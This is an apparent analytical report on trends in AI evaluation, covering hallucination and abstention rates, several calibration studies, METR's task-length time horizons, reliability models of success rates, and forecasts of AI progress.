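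Net scores have risen a great deal. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. Version 1.1 dropped questions that most models could answer, which lowered most scores, so the real gain is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

A model can earn a higher net score without becoming more cautious, though. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. It answered more questions correctly, but it also guessed more often instead of abstaining when uncertain.

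### Does the spread reflect training choices?

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. All three are among the strongest models available, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

Results for very small models support the same conclusion. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier table by Artificial Analysis. Such models know little, but they rarely answer when they don't know. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on this test was strongly related to model size among open-weight models. Knowledge appears to depend heavily on size, while willingness to guess can be high or low at any size.

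Part of the spread could come from the denominator. A model that knows more has only the harder questions left, and it may hold firm false beliefs about more of these. That would raise the rate for the most knowledgeable models, but it cannot explain why Google's rate fell from 88% to 4% in about a year. The most likely cause of that fall is a deliberate change in training.

The timing also fits the idea that developers improve what prominent benchmarks measure. Artificial Analysis published the test in November 2025 and soon added it to its Intelligence Index, and Google's rate fell sharply within a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same incentive and made different choices. One reason may be that the index rewards both knowledge and caution, so a developer can gain points by improving either.

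Google's Argon probably misses some correct answers because it is cautious. The three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2. Argon is not among them, so given its 4% hallucination rate, it must have answered no more than about two thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. It is unclear from the hallucination rate whether Argon knows less or declines questions it could have answered.

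Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to 43, and Argon would beat it if Argon's accuracy were above roughly 49%. Fable might therefore suit a student checking trivia better than a pharmacist.

### ConfidenceBench

Abstention shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below some threshold. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence as a number. It used 200 private four-option questions, 50 in each of four groups: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

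The answers were scored with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model's true chance of being right is p and it gives its confidence as q, its expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest when q equals p, so a model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. A model that guesses blindly and is right 25% of the time scores 0.1875 on average if it reports 25% confidence, and 0.61 if it reports 90%.

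Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103 to three decimals. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser's 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was also the most accurate model, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105. Someone with the same accuracy who gave the same confidence every time would score 0.208 at best, so the volunteer halved that score by recognizing which answers were less likely to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right. Its best possible score with constant confidence would have been 0.143, and its actual score was only 28% lower. On these questions, the volunteer judged their own answers better than the model did, even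 though their Brier scores are almost identical. A single volunteer can't represent people in general.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones in the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Newer models were not always better, but the example they give is Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, which did worse than Google's previous generation. That says little about the best models. Since the Brier score improves with accuracy, the advantage of larger models may also come partly from knowing more.

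Two features of the test make the results harder to interpret. Some OpenAI and Google models refused to reproduce words from copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, so the scores on those questions reflect a copyright policy. On the supposedly unknowable questions, models stated 25% confidence but guessed right considerably more often, so the wrong options must have been less plausible than intended. This makes the models look underconfident, though 25% was a sensible answer to a question with no visible clues.

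### Comparison with an exact Bayes-optimal reference

The right level of confidence for a single question is usually unknown. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, built a test in which the ideal probabilities can be computed. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language and gave each program a weight that halves with every added instruction. A model is given part of a hidden program's output and predicts the rest. To find the ideal probability of an outcome, take all the programs that fit the output shown and calculate the share of their total weight that belongs to programs producing that outcome.

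For example, suppose three programs fit. One has three instructions and predicts a 1, and the other two have five instructions each and predict a 0. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, so the ideal probability of a 1 is two thirds.

Ozelim and Zenil compared these values with the probabilities that models internally assign to the next token. A perfect match scores 1, the worst possible prediction scores 0, and pressing the keys for 0, 1 and "end" at random scores 0.5. Among nine OpenAI releases from May 2024 to July 2026, the oldest, GPT-4o, scored highest at 0.43. The later releases scored between 0.27 and 0.37, except the original GPT-5, which could not be scored because its probabilities were unavailable. Scores on this measure did not improve over the two years and may have fallen.

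The result is sound as a measurement, but it is weak evidence about calibration in ordinary use:

- The models did not know about the programming language or the weights. A model with different, reasonable expectations about what "a program" is would score badly.
- OpenAI exposes these probabilities only when reasoning is off or minimal, so the test excluded the feature that has improved newer models most.
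- About 89% of the mismatch in one half of the test concerned when the output would end. The ranking of models on that question did not carry over to predictions of the digits themselves.
- The researchers had selected the tasks for variety, so the reference was no longer the best predictor of them. It predicted the actual outputs worse than random key presses did, and 39 of 80 model runs beat it.

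The paper calls its measure "reference fidelity" rather than "calibration". In two open model families, training to follow instructions lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.39 in one and from 0.45 to 0.31 in the other. This agrees with the older finding about GPT-4, although it too rests mainly on predictions of when the output ends.

The study also shows why such tests are becoming rarer. By July 2026, OpenAI was the only one of four leading developers that still returned token probabilities for its newest models, so outsiders increasingly have to rely on the confidence that models state in words.

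### Two studies of newer models

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear improvement in calibration. The researchers showed 198 portraits to 14 models in June 2026 and to five new releases about four weeks later. They asked each model whether each face was real or AI-generated, and how confident it was in its answer. Most of the June models were overconfident, by up to 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

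Discrimination, measured as average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones, seems to have improved as well. The difference was 7.8 points for the best June model and 8.5, 9.3 and 12.4 points for three of the July models. This improvement matters more than the smaller calibration gap, because higher accuracy alone would not make a model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

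The comparison makes the July releases look somewhat better than it should, because the June group included older and cheaper models and the worst gap belonged to Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.5, the direct predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, was already underconfident by 6.8 points. An average gap near zero can also hide opposite errors that cancel out. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but called 23% of the real photographs fake, so a user would need to know that it errs toward "fake", whatever its confidence.

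*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison over time because accuracy barely changed. Models judged whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. One prompt asked the model for a verdict and how confident it was. Another also warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue both sides before deciding.

| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Calibration error, plain prompt | Calibration error, extended prompt |
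|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1 | 11.2 |

With the plain prompt, calibration improved between the two Gemini models and got slightly worse across the GPT and Claude releases. One would expect this if much of the improvement on other tests came from rising accuracy. More optimistically, Hsiao found that newer models can follow the extended prompt without losing accuracy, whereas older ones became slightly less accurate. But even with that prompt, GPT-5.4's calibration error was more than twice GPT-4o's.

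Wrong labels may account for some of this. Every model's accuracy is between 80% and 84%, which could mean that people would dispute many of the labels on the questions the models get wrong. If so, newer models that are right more often than their scores show would look increasingly overconfident.

The warning about overconfidence accounted for most of the extended prompt's effect, lowering the error by about 4 points on average, while arguing both sides had almost no effect on calibration. If one sentence can change the result that much, stated confidence depends on the prompt as well as on the model's ability to estimate whether its answers are correct. Overconfidence of this kind is easy to correct, and small differences between studies that used different prompts could be due to the prompts alone.

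### Calibration in release reports

Developers rarely publish the figures needed to tell whether calibration is improving. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models released after GPT-4, whose report was the last to include calibration curves (graphs of accuracy against confidence). None of the later reports contained a calibration measure, though some gave accuracy on factual questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration measures in a separate review of nine recent reports.

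The survey, from November 2026, covers models only up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it does not include what developers have published about the current generation. Developers that publish no calibration results may still have worked on calibration internally, but buyers cannot compare models on it without those results. Developers therefore have less reason to work on calibration than on abstention, for which Artificial Analysis publishes a ranking.

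Hu and colleagues argue that calibration will not improve by itself as models become more capable. They cite Cao and colleagues, who tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Larger models did do better on ConfidenceBench, but it used stated confidence on short questions, while Cao and colleagues measured how uncertainty builds up as a model writes long texts. The two results can both be true, and neither covers the largest current models.

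Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark report calibration alongside its main score. For tests with a clear right answer, this requires only one more number per question, the model's confidence. Hsiao's results suggest that testers would also have to agree on how to ask for that number, because a developer could lower its model's published calibration error by choosing a prompt that tells the model to be modest.

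## Task length and success rate as a basis for forecasts

Few researchers have measured calibration or consistency for long enough to give forecasters a trend to extend. Task length has a longer record, covering models since 2019, which is one reason forecasters rely heavily on METR's time horizons. METR estimates each model's horizon at both 50% and 80% success, so its data can also be used to test whether models eventually become dependable at tasks they first complete only occasionally, or never do.

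### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

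A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so the figure does not mean that the model works alone for almost five hours.

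A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times and levels

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, estimates a long-run doubling time of 196 days. For models since 2023, its estimate is about 131 days, or nearly sevenfold growth a year.

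Estimates of these horizons have become very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks and often can only guess how long they take people. *How to game the METR plot* points out a similar shortage in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours and METR had just 14 tasks in that range.

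Time horizon estimates depend more on choices in the analysis when models fail few of the tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability, but judged the improvement to be roughly on trend.

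METR updated its measurements in November with tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to these problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 131 days, a 2.3-fold error shifts a forecast by only about five months. A bias that grows with task length would distort forecasts more. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter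 than they should, and growth would look too slow.

A steady doubling time in the past is also weak evidence about the shape of future growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four curves, including one that levels off, fit the data equally well. If growth stays exponential, models would be able to do tasks that take a person 125 years by some point between mid-2031 and late 2033. Under one kind of accelerating growth, they could do so as early as mid-2028.

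Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line METR assumes between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is an example of the problem Lewis raised about capability scales, because an extra hour of task length does not represent a fixed amount of ability.

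### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. One reason to expect this, set out in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, is that a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

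P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

A task as long as the horizon succeeds half the time, one twice as long a quarter of the time, and one three times as long an eighth of the time. To find the length at which a model succeeds with probability p, solve the formula for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is about 0.32, and for 99% success, log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145. The next table applies the formula to a model with a six-hour horizon. The last column shows how many times the horizon at each success rate must double to reach six hours.

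| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon | Doublings behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 55 minutes | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 5 minutes | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 31 seconds | 9.4 |

An AI model's reliability can still be improving even if it succeeds on six-hour tasks half the time but reaches 99% success only on five-minute tasks. If the ratio between these two horizons stays fixed, the 99% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon and reaches any given length about six doublings later. That delay is about three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, and a little over two years if they double every 131 days. Reliability would have plateaued if the 99% horizon stopped growing while the 50% horizon continued to rise.

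### The measured ratios

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would strongly affect the result. It publishes 80% horizons, which allow a partial test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported the figures below for o3 and GPT-5 when GPT-5 came out. The other figures are METR's later estimates with the larger set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
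|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Every ratio is well below 0.32, so success falls more gradually with task length than the constant-hazard model predicts, and AI models fail more often than it predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon. Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

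A common way to allow for this is to add an exponent k to the formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the constant-hazard model. With k below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start of a task. *The Half-Life Tax* reports that Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data found k values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, close to GPT-5.2's ratio, and the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of it. A six-hour horizon at 50% would then mean about 19 seconds at 99%, and the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by ten doublings instead of six. The 99% horizon would still grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon, because k did not vary with model size in Hamilton's analysis and a fixed k keeps the ratio between the two horizons fixed.

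A value below 1 can arise because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, even if a model doesn't make fewer mistakes as it works. Hard tasks tend to produce failures early, so the attempts that last longer are mostly on easy tasks, and the average failure rate falls even if it is constant within each task. GPT-5 either always passed or always failed two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that differences between tasks matter a great deal. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* models these differences explicitly and concludes that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold.

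The ratios in the table also fall over time. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew nearly eightfold and the 80% horizon only three and a half times, with doubling times of about 3.3 and 5.4 months. If that continued, the delay before dependable performance would keep growing. The 80% horizon did rise, so this would not be a plateau. Had it stayed at o3's 20 minutes, the ratio for Opus 4.6 would be 0.03.

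It is uncertain whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened. If Opus 4.6's 50% horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, and its 80% horizon were unchanged, its ratio of 80% to 50% horizon would be the same as o3's. The estimates for o3 and GPT-5 also used a different set of tasks from those for the other models, and the older models' 80% horizons lie in the range where Fithian found that task length makes little difference. METR's March correction cannot explain the low ratios, because even taking the full 20% off GPT-5.2's 50% horizon would raise its ratio only to 0.17. METR considers the trends at 50% and 80% very similar and expects higher success rates to follow the same trend.

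People's success rates fall even more gradually with task length than models' do. Hamilton's value of k for the humans in METR's data was about 0.37, which implies that their 80% horizon is about one-twentieth as long as their 50% horizon. A falling ratio of 80% to 50% horizons may therefore mean that models are getting better at recovering from errors on long tasks, as people do, while still failing some short ones. It would be more worrying if 80% horizons stopped growing.

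### Horizons in other domains

Software may be a special case, so METR compared horizons on nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The growth rates were generally similar to the seven-month doubling for software, but the horizons themselves differed widely. Horizons for clicking through ordinary computer programs by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The self-driving horizon grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

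A domain whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than software's is five to seven doublings behind. Under the constant-hazard model, the horizon for 99% success is about as far behind the horizon for 50% success. If horizons grow at the same rate in both domains, the weaker domain reaches today's software level after a fixed delay. The self-driving horizon doubles more slowly, so it falls further behind software every year.

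Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* warns that a model can have an hour-long time horizon in one field and fail at much shorter tasks in another. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the typical task took people under two minutes, but the best systems in July 2025 solved little more than 40%. The warning still applies, although the gap in computer use may now be smaller because models' vision has improved greatly since then.

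### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Ordinary work often has neither, and the people who do it know much about the project that the instructions leave out. METR therefore compares its task lengths to the time a new hire or freelancer would need. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the graph often treat it as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, although METR says the graph does not show this.

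The November update began to address this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had seen something similar in Claude Mythos 5, which made poor choices about what to measure and which information to put first on an open-ended research task.

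These results show that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, but they don't measure how fast models are improving at either. If judgment is improving as fast as coding, forecasters need only add a fixed delay to forecasts based on coding tasks. If it is improving more slowly, those forecasts will become less accurate each year even with the delay.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI, and argues that the gap between them is growing. For September 2026, the index implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal horizons about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the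 ratios were 33 and 41.

The internal figures are valuable because they come from real work, but the size of the gap depends a lot on the conversion. If the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had grown at METR's post-2023 rate until September, it would have reached about 3.5 hours, or 18 times OpenAI's internal figure. Impossible requests could account for more of the gap, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15% of requests at every length were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Under the constant-hazard model, its 80% horizon would then be about a quarter of what it would be if every request were possible. If 20% of requests were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

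*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) avoids the conversion by giving models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them have the highest scores on Epoch's index. This supports Naam's view of the present level, but a single round of tests cannot show whether the gap is growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

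The strongest evidence of faster progress also concerns well-specified tasks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

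Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4 times. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Readers cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

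If the ratios between time horizons at different success rates hold, faster growth shortens the delay before models become reliable at tasks of a given length. A delay of six doublings lasts 26 months at the post-2023 rate and would last about 13 months at twice that rate. But the assessment measured an index of headline scores, not horizons at high success rates, so it cannot show whether the ratios have held.

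### What forecasters expect

If one general ability drives progress, forecasters can extend the trend in task length and allow a fixed delay for high success rates and weak domains. METR's expectation that 99% success will follow the same trend fits this view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this view furthest, writing that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) perhaps less than a year away. In RSI, AI systems improve their successors with little human help. Mowshowitz cites METR's twofold estimate and the lack of any visible bottleneck. The forecast assumes that choosing good research directions will improve along with coding, which METR's judgment tasks leave in doubt.

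In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, extrapolated to a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, and Cotra now considers the forecast much too conservative.

Forecasts have also been too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success on tasks, might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 reached 55 minutes that December.

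A forecaster who thinks developers improve one domain at a time would make a separate forecast for each domain and ask who is paying for the training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so coding and mathematics should keep improving faster than work that depends on judgment. Spending also limits how long the pace can last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest. Its median forecast still puts artificial general intelligence only three years away.

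If scores are inflated, forecasters would need to discount the trend itself, because horizons on private or real work should grow more slowly than METR's and adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast. Naam comes closest to this position, but objects to benchmark designers choosing tidy tasks, not to test answers leaking. Two or three more rounds of internal figures from OpenAI and Google, with the same kinds of tasks each time, would be a good test of this explanation.

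The remaining explanation is that developers improve what others measure. If so, we should see sudden changes instead of a smooth trend. METR's new judgment tasks could test this. If incentives are the main cause of the models' weakness on open-ended tasks, scores on such tasks should rise quickly now that METR reports them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative evaluations and told MIT Technology Review that this weakness was no surprise.
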